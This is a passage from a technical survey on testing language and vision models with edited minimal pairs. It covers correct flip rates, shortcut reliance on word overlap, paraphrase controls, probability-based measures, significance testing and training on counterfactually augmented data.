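But the classifier may be detecting signs of a repair instead of the flaw. Patches usually add code, such as a safety check. On the 125 pairs where the patch shortened the function, the classifier was typically right only 55% of the time. The patched version is longer in 87.5% of all pairs, so showing a model both versions together would also give it a strong clue to the answer.

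Extra information about vulnerabilities doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Kaniewski and colleagues supplied ideal background knowledge instead of searching for it, the correct flip rate was still only 51%. But that knowledge concerns known flaws and may not include how the rest of the program uses the function. *MAVUL* (Li, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this more directly by giving agents tools to follow the code from one function to another. For testers who want to keep the single-function format, Cichoń and Dmitruk's recommendation is to use only pairs that experts can decide without the surrounding code.

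### Memes that become harmful when one part changes

A meme combines an image with short text, and it can be harmful even if neither part is harmful alone. Saha and colleagues built the MuPHI dataset to test whether models recognise this. They started with 1,400 image descriptions and captions that other researchers had written to test the safeguards of image generators. After removing descriptions that were too abstract, they generated the images and placed the captions on them. For the harmless versions, a language model suggested positive phrases that fitted the image, and people chose among them. Two people reviewed each meme. The dataset has 659 harmful and 971 harmless memes and covers hate speech, physical harm, pornography and fraud.

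The flip test uses 457 MuPHI pairs with the same image but different text. One pair shows a person eating with chopsticks. The caption "strange food tastes" makes the meme a slur on East Asian food, while "lunch break" makes it harmless.

Another 1,050 pairs come from Facebook Hateful Memes, a 2020 dataset. The memes in each pair have the same text but different images. In one pair, the text advertises a truck that comes with a dishwasher. With one image it is a joke about an appliance, and with the other it insults a woman by calling her the dishwasher.

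Most tested models changed their answers on fewer than half of the pairs. The highest correct flip rate was 35% on the text edits and 25% on the image edits.

Ordinary scores on MuPHI help to explain this. Saha and colleagues tested models without further training on 96 memes, half of them harmful. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which is close to accuracy on a balanced test like this one:

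| Models | Macro-F1 | Harmful memes flagged | Harmless memes cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | 45.9–67.3% | 87.5–97.8% | 15–47.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 72.9% | 89.6% |

The open models flagged most memes, harmful and harmless alike, much as GPT-5.2 did with code. They cleared so few harmless memes that their correct flip rate would be low even if they flagged every harmful one.

The chart of flip rates doesn't name its models, but GPT-5.5 is probably not among them. If the memes formed pairs, its accuracies on the two kinds of meme would imply a correct flip rate of at least 62% (72.9% + 89.6% − 100%), far above the reported maximum of 35%. This inference isn't certain, because the accuracies come from 96 memes and the flip rates from 457 pairs. Still, the 35% doesn't establish a limit for the best models.

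The results after training are harder to reconcile. Saha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, first on labels and then with rewards for sound reasoning. It reached a macro-F1 of 96.9% on the 96 test memes. If those memes formed pairs, the correct flip rate would have to be at least 94%. The reported rate on MuPHI's test pairs is 25.1%, so the two figures can't come from the same model on the same memes. Either the pairs are much harder than the ordinary test, or the flip test used a version of the model trained on different data.

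MuPHI's text edits may also make the test easier than it looks. The harmful captions come from the original prompts, while a language model that was told to be positive wrote many of the harmless ones. "Strange food tastes" and "lunch break" share no words, so a program that read only the captions might learn to tell the two kinds apart. The Facebook pairs don't have this problem because the text is the same in both versions. Training on MuPHI seems to teach models something specific to that dataset. With three training methods, models scored 90–92% on MuPHI but averaged 38–60% on three other meme datasets.

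Smaller edits would leave fewer clues of this kind. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) lists edits to a single word or object that would change a meme's label. One meme jokes about ripping up a "study guide" after a failed test, and replacing those words with "Quran" would make it hostile to a religion. But a model that flags any mention of the Quran would correctly change its answer without considering the image, so the test would also need harmless memes that contain the word.

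## What a missing flip shows, and the controls it needs

With two labels, a model that gives the same answer before and after a label-changing edit must be wrong once. The edited-pair test goes further and attributes the error to one particular cause. When the actor and the judge trade places, the reasoning is:

1. The edit changed the gold label.
2. The edit did not change pair overlap.
3. The model's answer did not change.
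4. So the model relied on overlap.

Statement 4 doesn't strictly follow from the first three, which show only that the edit didn't change whatever determined the answer, or didn't change it enough. The answer could have depended on the shared words or on anything else the edit left unchanged.

### Other reasons for an unchanged answer

Statement 1 is sometimes false. For example, most labellers judged that 89 crowd-written edits to the restaurant reviews that Klein used had not changed the intended label. Even if the label did change, at least four things other than the overlap shortcut could explain a missing flip.

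The model may be biased towards one label. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each of 100 patients needed resources such as laboratory tests, and it answered "yes" for 99 of them. Small edits could hardly change such answers, just as GPT-5.2 kept flagging code after most security fixes.

The model may also lack knowledge that the task requires. A model that can't interpret passive sentences can't work out who paid whom, even if it isn't relying on a shortcut.

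A third possibility is that the model never used the edited part of the text. Software may cut off a long input before the edit, or the model may recognise a familiar problem and repeat the usual answer. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six leading models on altered programming problems. Even when 90% of the problem was missing, the models' code passed the original tests in 85% of cases. The models also often ignored edits that changed the task.

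Finally, the model may use a different shortcut, such as guessing the label from the hypothesis alone. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) found that this method was right on 57% of their items based on SNLI and 51% of those based on MultiNLI, compared with 33% for random guessing. A model that uses only the hypothesis can't respond to edits to the premise, so it would fail the actor and judge test even though it doesn't count shared words.

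### A two-by-two design

A tester can separate the overlap shortcut from most of these rivals by varying the label and the overlap independently. Take an original that the model labels correctly, with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Here are four edits of it, with coverage in brackets:

| | Overlap stays high | Overlap becomes low |
|---|---|---|
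| Label stays the same | The judge was paid by the singer / The singer paid the judge (1.0) | The judge was paid by the actor / A performer gave someone money (0) |
| Label changes | The judge was paid by the actor / The judge paid the actor (1.0) | The judge was paid by the actor / Someone gave a performer money (0) |

Each explanation predicts a pattern of answers:

| Explanation | Same label, high overlap | Same label, low overlap | Changed label, high overlap | Changed label, low overlap |
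|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the meaning | entailment | entailment | non-entailment | non-entailment |
| Overlap shortcut | entailment | non-entailment | entailment | non-entailment |
| Bias towards "entailment" | entailment | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| Can't tell who paid whom | entailment | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| Doesn't use the edited text | entailment | entailment | entailment | entailment |
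| Matches related words in any order | entailment | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| Uses the hypothesis alone | depends on wording | depends on wording | depends on wording | depends on wording |

The usual edited-pair test covers only edits that change the label and keep overlap high, where five of the seven explanations predict the same wrong answer. The most useful addition is edits that keep the label and lower the overlap. A model that relies on overlap is likely to change its answer on these even though the correct answer stays the same, which is the reverse bias described earlier. Unfamiliar vocabulary can produce the same result, because a model that hasn't learned that actors are performers will also answer "non-entailment". The tester should use common words and check that the model has learned what they mean.

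A few more items distinguish between the explanations under which the model always answers "entailment". If the hypothesis is "A farmer sold a horse", a model with a strong label bias still answers "entailment", but one that matches related words doesn't. The tester can also ask "Who received the money?" before and after swapping the roles in the premise. If the model answers correctly both times, it has used the edited words and can interpret the passive.

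Yang and colleagues ran a similar check on medical questions. They swapped the words that indicate a patient's gender, then asked "Is this patient male?" Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 87% of cases and the 70B version in 96%. So when the same models kept the same answer after a gender swap in other questions, the cause was not a failure to detect the changed words.

The tester can detect a model that uses only the hypothesis by swapping the roles in all four premises. Each hypothesis then occurs once with each label, and the word overlap stays the same.

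### Lowering the overlap on purpose

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's automated search for shortcuts, covers the case where the label stays the same and the overlap falls. Each suspected pattern is a short program that returns true or false. For example, one program tests whether more than half the words of the shorter sentence also occur in the other. Before editing anything, UNMASK takes the examples where the pattern points to the wrong label and checks whether the model predicts that label unusually often.

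GPT-4o then writes the edits, the program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct answer is still the same. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the gold label. A pattern counts as a confirmed shortcut only if the drop in the suggested label's probability is statistically significant and larger than three percentage points. These are six of the ten patterns from MultiNLI:

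| Pattern | Label it suggests | Odds ratio in the data | Mean change in probability | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 points | yes | yes |
| Over half the words shared | entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 points | yes | yes |
| Jaccard similarity above 0.4 | entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 points | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 points | yes | yes |
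| "There" or "is" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 points | yes | no |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 points | no | no |

Together with HANS, the first three rows make a much stronger case for the overlap shortcut than missing flips alone. A bias towards "entailment" would explain BERT's errors on HANS, but it wouldn't explain why the probability of entailment falls when shared words are removed. The drops probably overestimate the effect of overlap somewhat. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a rewrite can't hold everything else fixed and that their edits often removed several patterns at once.

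The pattern in the last row has the strongest correlation in the data, but the test did not confirm that either model relies on it. That result is only weak evidence that the models ignore the pattern. The average drop was 7.4 points, nearly as large as for negation. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm an effect.

To check that the procedure doesn't confirm everything, Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to words such as "excellent" and "stupid" in film reviews. These words express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect, so they shouldn't count as shortcuts. The procedure confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test, and the average changes in probability were below one point.

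### Changing the words but not the label or the overlap

The MERGE test covers the case where neither the label nor the overlap changes. Zgreabăn and colleagues replace a noun, verb or adjective that occurs in both sentences, such as changing "actor" to "singer". They get the new word from models that fill in blanks. It must have the same part of speech as the old word, be more probable than the old word in both sentences, and not already occur in either. In a check of 100 items from each of three datasets, 91% to 100% were fluent with the reasoning intact, and all the problems were with fluency.

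A model that uses the meaning and one that counts shared words should both keep their answers, so this cell can't expose the shortcut. It does show how often the model changes its answer because of a particular word.

Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that models generalise poorly. They count an original as solved if the model gets at least a given share of its variants right, and ask how high this share can be before the score falls below the model's accuracy on the originals. The limit was about 50% for most models, and the highest limits were 58% for a version of BERT and 54% for Llama 3.1 8B.

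These figures are less damning than they look. Let $S(t)$ be the share of originals for which the model gets at least a fraction $t$ of the variants right. Its average over all thresholds is the model's average accuracy on the variants:

$$\int_0^1 S(t)\,dt = \text{accuracy on variants}.$$

This accuracy was close to accuracy on the originals, so the reported threshold is roughly where the curve $S(t)$ crosses its average. A curve that falls linearly crosses its average at 50%, whether it falls by two points or by fifty. A nearly perfectly consistent model could therefore get the same threshold as an erratic one.

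A more informative figure from the same work is that when models got the original right, they also got 97% of its variants right, so a harmless replacement made only about 3% of correct answers wrong. If a role swap also changed about 3% of a model's answers, there would be little reason to think the model had responded to the roles.

### Why a correct flip does not prove understanding

A correct flip shows only that the model used something that differed between the two versions, not that it understands the relation between the two texts. In the BoolQ example about the White House, a rule based on overlap got both questions right without using the date.

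Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as having only negative predictive power. A wrong answer proves that the model departs from the correct decision boundary near the original example, but right answers can't prove that it follows the boundary everywhere nearby, because nobody can write and label every possible edit. If a model's consistency is 80%, meaning it gets 80% of contrast sets entirely right, it can be right on every nearby input for at most about 80% of the originals, and the true figure may be much lower. Gardner and colleagues point out that ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

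Adding more edits of the same kind doesn't remove a test's blind spot. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) analyses models that read values from charts. Suppose a model reads every value 10% too high. If a tester doubles all the values in the chart, the model's readings double too, and the error stays hidden however many charts the tester tries. Adding 5 to every value exposes the error, because the readings rise by 5.5. If a model instead reads every value 3 too high, only doubling, of these two edits, exposes the error. In the experiments, the two numerical edits flagged 57 and 48 of 64 cases, while swapping the chart's labels flagged only 2 of 31.

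Text edits can also miss failures. A thousand correct flips on passive sentences would be good evidence that a model can handle passives, but the model might still fail on relative clauses. Varied edits give stronger evidence because fewer crude rules would get them all right.

### When minimal pairs mispredict behaviour in use

A failure on edited pairs may also say little about how often a model fails in practice. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, showed this for machine translation from English to German. Testers often give a translation system a correct translation and a slightly altered one, then check which gets the higher score. The score is the average log-probability per token of the translation $Y$, given the source sentence $X$:

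$$\text{score}(Y \mid X) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid X, y_{<i}).$$

Vamvas and Sennrich tested for two errors that such systems hardly ever make. One was replacing nouns with *Ding* ("thing"), and the other was using the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative. For comparison, they tested for two errors that do occur, dropping the negative prefix *un-* and leaving out a clause. They used large systems and smaller "distilled" ones trained on the large systems' output, with three training runs of each. The table shows how often the systems preferred the correct version:

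| Suspected error | Large, human-written pairs | Large, machine-written pairs | Distilled, human-written pairs | Distilled, machine-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ding* for a noun | 99.1% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Wrong genitive | 95.4% | 99.9% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Missing *un-* | 94.0% | 96.7% | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Missing clause | 75.5% | 87.7% | 71.3% | 86.3% |

With human-written pairs, the distilled systems appear to prefer the wrong genitive about 9% of the time, although they almost never write it. This happens because the test compares two translations that the systems would never produce. For one sentence about a committee vote, a system's own translation scored −0.09, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 91%. The human translation scored −3.61 (3%), and the wrong version, with *Ding*, scored −2.34 (10%). Most of these false alarms disappeared when the pairs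 came from other translation programs, whose wording was closer to what the systems write.

Some of the improvement may come from easier examples. Machine translations often avoid the difficult construction, and the genitive test shrank from 3,404 pairs to 635. Vamvas and Sennrich accept this because they want the test to resemble actual use, but they still recommend human-written pairs for testing how a system handles unusual text. Sennrich had noted in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (2016) that comparing two given translations does not show which of all possible translations the system gives the highest probability.

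A classifier normally has to choose a label, so the forced choice isn't a problem, but the mismatch with real inputs still matters. If only one in a thousand pairs given to a matching program has the same words in different roles, a correct flip rate of 20% exposes a serious fault that users will rarely encounter. To estimate the error rate in use, a tester also has to find out how common such pairs are.

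### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase

Models sometimes change their answers after any edit, so a flip rate needs a baseline. Yang and colleagues took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the answer, and compared the effect of swapping words such as "he" and "she" with the effect of paraphrasing a sentence. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.27$). Without the paraphrase baseline, the 14.9% could be mistaken for gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.038$), but it was only 1.4 percentage points.

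They then re-examined a published test of medical advice, MedPerturb, using 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions about each. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or made the language more colourful. Two Llama models and five ways of measuring the effect gave 120 tests. Only five showed an effect significantly larger than that of a paraphrase, all for colourful language and the 8B model. However, the 120 tests cover only 24 combinations of edit, question and model, each measured in five ways, and the five significant results come from two of these combinations.

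Yang and colleagues matched the paraphrases to the edits by size, because paraphrases that change more of the text cause more flips. On two of the questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 5–6% of its answers when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 13–14% when it altered 60%. The researchers therefore had a language model write each paraphrase to change nearly the same share of tokens as its matched edit, with up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point. This worked for 98% of the gender edits. It often failed for the uncertain and colourful edits, which rewrote much of the text, and the paraphrases that missed their target always changed too few tokens. The surviving effects of colourful language may therefore be slightly exaggerated.

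A simpler baseline added one irrelevant sentence before each description. Compared with this baseline, the uncertain and colourful edits seemed to have many more significant effects, probably because they changed far more text.

Running the same question several times isn't a sufficient control either, because it can't measure how a model reacts to harmless rewording. In 14 of the 24 combinations, answers differed more between the original and the edit than between repeated runs of the original. In 12 of those 14, the edit had no significant effect when compared with a paraphrase. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference between these results.

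These results don't show that the models are unbiased. Most of the tests compare the size of changes in the answers but ignore their direction, so they can miss a modest shift that consistently favours one group. In another set of decisions, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the 70B model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but this was not significantly larger than the change after a paraphrase. Paraphrases may also alter the meaning slightly, which would raise the baseline and make real effects harder to detect.

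### Using the control when the answer should change

In an edited-pair test, the model's answers should flip. The paraphrase control estimates how many of the correct flips would have occurred after any edit of the same size. Suppose a model correctly labels 100 originals as matches. It changes 20 answers to "non-match" after the label-changing edits and 12 after the paraphrases. All 20 flips are correct, but the model may have made only about eight of them because the meaning changed.

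Here the paraphrase must match the edit in both size and word overlap between the two sentences. An ordinary paraphrase often replaces shared words, and a model that relies on overlap will change its answer when they disappear. The tester would then mistake the shortcut for random instability. For the actor and the judge, a possible control is "By the actor, the judge was paid", which reorders the premise but keeps the words and the roles, although it sounds a little stiff. Another option is to replace a shared word in both sentences, as MERGE does.

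If some paraphrases accidentally change the label, a good model will change its answer on those too, which raises the baseline rate of changed answers. In an edited-pair test, this can make a good model look as if it ignores the meaning, whereas in a bias test it can hide a real bias.

### Measuring changes in probability

A missing flip doesn't prove that the model ignored the edit. If the probability of "match" falls from 95% to 60% after a label-changing edit, the model has responded strongly, but its prediction is still "match". Changes in probability can reveal responses that the flip rate doesn't count.

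For edits that keep the label, *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measures the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer across different forms of a physics problem. Its threshold for calling a model sensitive is a drop of 0.5, which would lower a probability from 90% to 55%. With two possible answers, that drop wouldn't cause a flip because the correct answer would still be the more likely one.

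Yang and colleagues compare the whole distribution of answers before the edit, $P$, with the distribution after it, $Q$. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac12\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The divergence between two answer distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. A fall in "yes" from 95% to 85% gives a divergence of about 0.02 but does not count as a flip. In simulations with effects of a known size, the divergence reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate usually missed.

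Their test on short biographies shows the same thing with real data. Qwen3 models had to decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For the 32B model, swapping the gender caused only 0.7 percentage points more flips than a paraphrase, but swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the 8B model's extra flips were no longer significant ($p = 0.09$), but the difference in divergence still was ($p < 0.0001$).

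The divergence doesn't indicate direction. For label-changing edits, a tester should also check whether the probability of the old label fell, and whether it fell by more than after the paraphrase. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports both kinds of edit side by side for models that score how well a caption fits an image. With $s$ as the score, $c$ the original caption, $c'$ a paraphrase and $c^\dagger$ a caption that has become false, the two main measures for an image $I$ are the averages of

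$$|s(I,c)-s(I,c')| \qquad\text{and}\qquad s(I,c)-s(I,c^\dagger).$$

A good model has a low first average and a high second one. The two aren't directly comparable because random increases and decreases cancel out in the second average but not in the first. To compare the two kinds of edit fairly, a tester should calculate the signed difference for both.

Yang and colleagues note that users can't get probabilities for some commercial models, such as Claude, and that probabilities are hard to interpret for open-ended answers. In those cases, a tester can instead repeat each question and use the share of runs that give each answer.

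### How certain is a flip rate?

Suppose a model makes 20 correct flips in 100 pairs. If the pairs are a random sample of those the tester cares about, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100}} = 0.20 \pm 0.078,$$

or about 12% to 28%. With 1,000 pairs and the same rate, it would be about 17.5% to 22.5%. The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If the model makes no flips in 100 pairs, it gives an interval of zero width, but a model with a true flip rate of 3% would also produce no flips about 5% of the time. Even a complete absence of flips in a small test is therefore compatible with a few flips in a larger one.

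For more complicated measures, a tester can use the bootstrap. A program draws pairs at random with replacement, as many as the test contains, and recalculates the measure. It repeats this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. It must draw whole pairs because the two answers in a pair are related. For tests with a paraphrase control, Yang and colleagues draw the original, its edit and its paraphrase together. Drawing the two kinds of edit separately would lose the link between them and make the difference look less certain than it is. If several edits share one original, the program should draw the original with all its edits.

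McNemar's test is a simple way to compare two yes-or-no results on the same items. In the example with 20 flips after edits and 12 after paraphrases, suppose that six originals flipped both times. Then $b = 14$ flipped only after the label-changing edit and $c = 6$ only after the paraphrase. If the two kinds of edit were equally likely to cause flips, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. The test statistic is

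$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(14-6)^2}{20} = 3.2,$$

which is below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. So 20% against 12% isn't convincing evidence in a test of 100 pairs. With 500 pairs and the same proportions, the statistic would be 16. (When $b + c$ is small, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution is safer.)

The same test can compare correct flips with reversed ones. For the code models tested on newly disclosed security flaws, the statistic is only 1.2 for PatchCon (18 correct, 12 reversed) but 9 for DELTA (14 correct, 2 reversed).

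Testers who try many edits also need a stricter significance threshold. Even if none of the edits had any effect, 120 tests at the 5% level would produce about six significant results. Yang and colleagues divided the 5% threshold by 12, the number of tests in each group, so a result counted as significant only if its $p$-value was below about 0.4%.

These calculations don't account for differences between training runs. Two models trained on the same data with different random starting points can be equally accurate on ordinary examples but behave differently on edited ones. Over three runs of one training method for BERT, Ravuru and Srivastava found a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points on HANS, compared with 0.3 on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. Vamvas and Sennrich's large translation systems varied by 3.7 points on missing clauses and 0.1 on *Ding*. The interval over pairs is enough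 to support a claim about one released model. But a tester needs several runs of each training method to show that one reduces the shortcut more than another, because a four-point difference on HANS could come from the starting points alone.

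## Models trained on edited pairs

The simplest way to raise a model's flip rate is to train it on edits like those in the test. Edited pairs are informative because they break a pattern that holds almost everywhere in the original training data. Once the training data include similar edits, the test pairs are no longer unusual, and the model can pass by learning either the intended rule or a new shortcut that works for that kind of edit.

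### Retraining on PAWS and HANS

Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs made from Quora questions to Quora's own training pairs and retrained six models. These are the accuracies on other PAWS pairs from Quora:

| Model | How it works | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Compares the words and two-word phrases of each question | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| DecAtt | Matches individual words, ignoring their order | 33.3% | 67.4% |
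| BiLSTM | Reads each question in sequence | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| ESIM | Reads in sequence, then combines the two questions | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| DIIN | Compares phrases across the two questions | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | Processes both questions together | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Training on the edited pairs did not reduce BERT's accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs, which stayed at 90.5%. Most of the PAWS pairs are non-paraphrases, so a model that always answered "non-paraphrase" would score about 69% on them. Only BERT and DIIN clearly exceeded that score. DecAtt's accuracy doubled even though it ignores word order, probably in large part because it learned to answer "non-paraphrase" more often.

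The improvement carried over only partly to sentences from another source. Zhang and colleagues measured this for DIIN with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher the better a model ranks paraphrases above non-paraphrases. On Wikipedia pairs, training on Quora edits raised the area from 46.0% to 70.5%, while training on Wikipedia edits raised it to 92.9%. On Quora pairs, training on Wikipedia edits raised it from 32.4% to 58.5%, while training on Quora edits raised it to 77.8%. In both cases, training on the other source gave only a little over half the gain, although the same program had swapped the words in both sets.

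The makers of HANS ran a similar experiment. They added 30,000 new examples, built from HANS's own thirty templates, to MultiNLI's training set. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. To check whether it had merely memorised the templates, they repeated the training five times, each time withholding six templates and testing on those six. On the withheld templates, BERT's average accuracy on non-entailments rose from 12% to 56%, but its accuracy on entailments fell from 97% to 73%. The averages hide large differences:

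| Withheld template | Gold label | MultiNLI only | Other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | non-entailment | 25% | 97% |
| Conjunction | non-entailment | 39% | 8% |
| Passive, roles reversed | non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| Passive, roles kept | entailment | 100% | 0% |
| Clause after "because" | entailment | 100% | 3% |

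BERT's results on the two passive templates come from different training runs. In one, the added data contained only passives that kept the roles, and BERT accepted every passive that reversed them. In the other, the added data contained only reversed passives, and BERT rejected every passive that kept the roles. It seems to have linked the passive construction with whichever label it had seen. After either run, BERT's correct flip rate on pairs like the one about the actor and the judge would be 0%.

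The improvement also extended to some sentences unlike any in HANS. These were comparisons, such as whether the cat is nastier than the dog, again with complete word overlap. BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short non-entailments, but only from 26% to 33% on longer ones.

### Debiasing can move the errors

Rajaee and colleagues compared three ways to reduce the overlap bias without adding edits. "Long-tuning" trains for 20 passes through MultiNLI instead of three. The "forgettable examples" method adds a second round of training on about 66,000 examples that a simple bag-of-words model never learned, or learned once and then forgot. "Product of experts" combines the main model's probabilities $p_m$ with those of a weak model, $p_w$, during training:

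$$y = \text{softmax}(\log p_w + \log p_m).$$

If the weak model is already right and confident, the combined error is small and the main model learns little from that example. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the weak model's shortcuts don't solve. These are the results for BERT, including a test on WANLI, an NLI dataset written by GPT-3 and filtered by people:

| Method | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | WANLI |
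|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 98.5% | 29.3% | 56.9% |
| Long-tuning | 83.4% | 99.0% | 32.6% | 58.0% |
| Forgettable examples | 82.7% | 91.8% | 55.9% | 59.0% |
| Product of experts | 80.0% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 71.6% |

Product of experts more than doubled BERT's accuracy on non-entailments but made it miss many entailments. The share of HANS examples that BERT labeled "entailment" fell from about 85% to about 55%, so much of the gain may reflect a weaker preference for that label. If the examples formed edited pairs, BERT's correct flip rate would have been 28–29% before and between 34% and 62% after. However, the large gain on WANLI suggests that the method does more than change the preferred label.

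The forgettable examples led to higher overall accuracy on HANS (73.8% against 66.9%). Surprisingly, they worked about as well when Rajaee and colleagues removed the non-entailments with complete coverage, so the model's improvement on HANS evidently didn't depend on examples that directly contradict the overlap rule.

None of the three methods helped when the hypothesis shared few words with the premise, so a debiased model can score higher on HANS and still reject many true hypotheses of this kind.

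### Why single features come to predict labels

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, explain how data collection creates shortcuts and when edits can remove them. They start from an ideal dataset with two labels, in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, predicts the label:

$$P(y=1 \mid x_i=1) = \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every feature } i.$$

Gardner and colleagues set a strict standard. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but they want even this correlation removed from a test of language understanding, because a competent reader judges the whole sentence.

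Now suppose that the person collecting the data draws examples from this ideal dataset but is reluctant to pair feature $i$ with label 0. Whenever such an example comes up, the person discards it with probability $r_i$ and draws another. Only a share $1-r_i$ of the label-0 examples with the feature survive, so

$$P(y=1 \mid x_i=1) = \frac{1}{1+(1-r_i)} = \frac{1}{2-r_i}.$$

If the person discards 10% of these examples, 52.6% of the remaining examples with the feature have label 1. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this percentage, but it makes the correlation easier to detect. The deviation from 50% is about half a standard error with 100 occurrences of the feature and more than five standard errors with 10,000.

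The same model gives an idea of how strong the overlap pattern in MultiNLI is. If complete coverage and the label were otherwise unrelated, writers would have had to discard about 94% of non-entailments with complete coverage to produce the 89% share of entailments. (In reality they probably never thought of most of them.)

To see what editing does, take the simplest case, in which the edit leaves the feature in place and changes the label with probability $s$. If a share $p$ of the originals with the feature had label 1, the share among the edited examples is

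$$p(1-s) + (1-p)s = \tfrac12 + (p-\tfrac12)(1-2s).$$

The correlation disappears if the edits change the label half the time. If they change it every time, the correlation is just as strong but reversed. More generally, Gardner and colleagues prove that edits that treat features independently remove the correlation from biased data only if they change the label half the time for each feature or always add or remove the feature. The second condition is impractical in language.

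This condition applies to the edited examples on their own. If the originals stay in the training data and each has one label-changing edit, the original and reversed correlations cancel for any feature the edit leaves unchanged, so edited pairs with fixed overlap can teach a model to stop relying on overlap. But the words that change can introduce a new shortcut. If editors turn every entailment into a non-entailment by adding "not", then "not" predicts the label. Gardner and colleagues accept that human editors won't treat features independently, and they offer their result as guidance for monitoring edits, not as a guarantee.

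### When the edits cover too few features

Counterfactually augmented data is training data made of original examples and their label-changing edits. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) collected such data for NLI by asking crowd workers to change an SNLI premise or hypothesis as little as possible so that a different label became correct. The edits made it harder to guess the label from the hypothesis alone.

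Training on edited pairs did not make models better in general. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared RoBERTa trained on 8,300 examples, made up of 1,700 SNLI originals and their edited versions, with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The model trained on the edited set was no more accurate on MultiNLI. It did beat a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but adding other data would also have done that. One likely reason the edited set did no better than ordinary data is that it was less varied, with only about 70% as many different two- to four-word phrases.

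One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Models trained on the edited data did worse on this test than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone, perhaps because the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Huang and colleagues also tried HANS-like challenge examples but didn't report those results in detail because the models scored below 3%.

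Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. In one of their examples, two children are eating a pizza, and an edit makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Only the verb differs between the two versions, so a simple model trained on such pairs gives weight only to verbs. It then misses an edit that changes "two children" to "three children", which a model trained on ordinary data might catch.

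They prove a version of this for a linear model with genuine features, whose relation to the label is stable, and spurious ones, whose relation can change. If the edits change all the genuine features, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones. If the edits change only some, the remaining genuine features look just as irrelevant as the spurious ones. Let $\mu_{r1}$ be the average strength of the edited genuine features, with the strength of all genuine features scaled to a length of 1. In their setting, training on the edits is worse than training without them if

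$$\lVert \mu_{r1} \rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77.$$

Joshi and He then sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them edits, and the comparison set had the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs:

| Training data | Tested on word replacements | Tested on insertions | Tested on number changes | Tested on negations |
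|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
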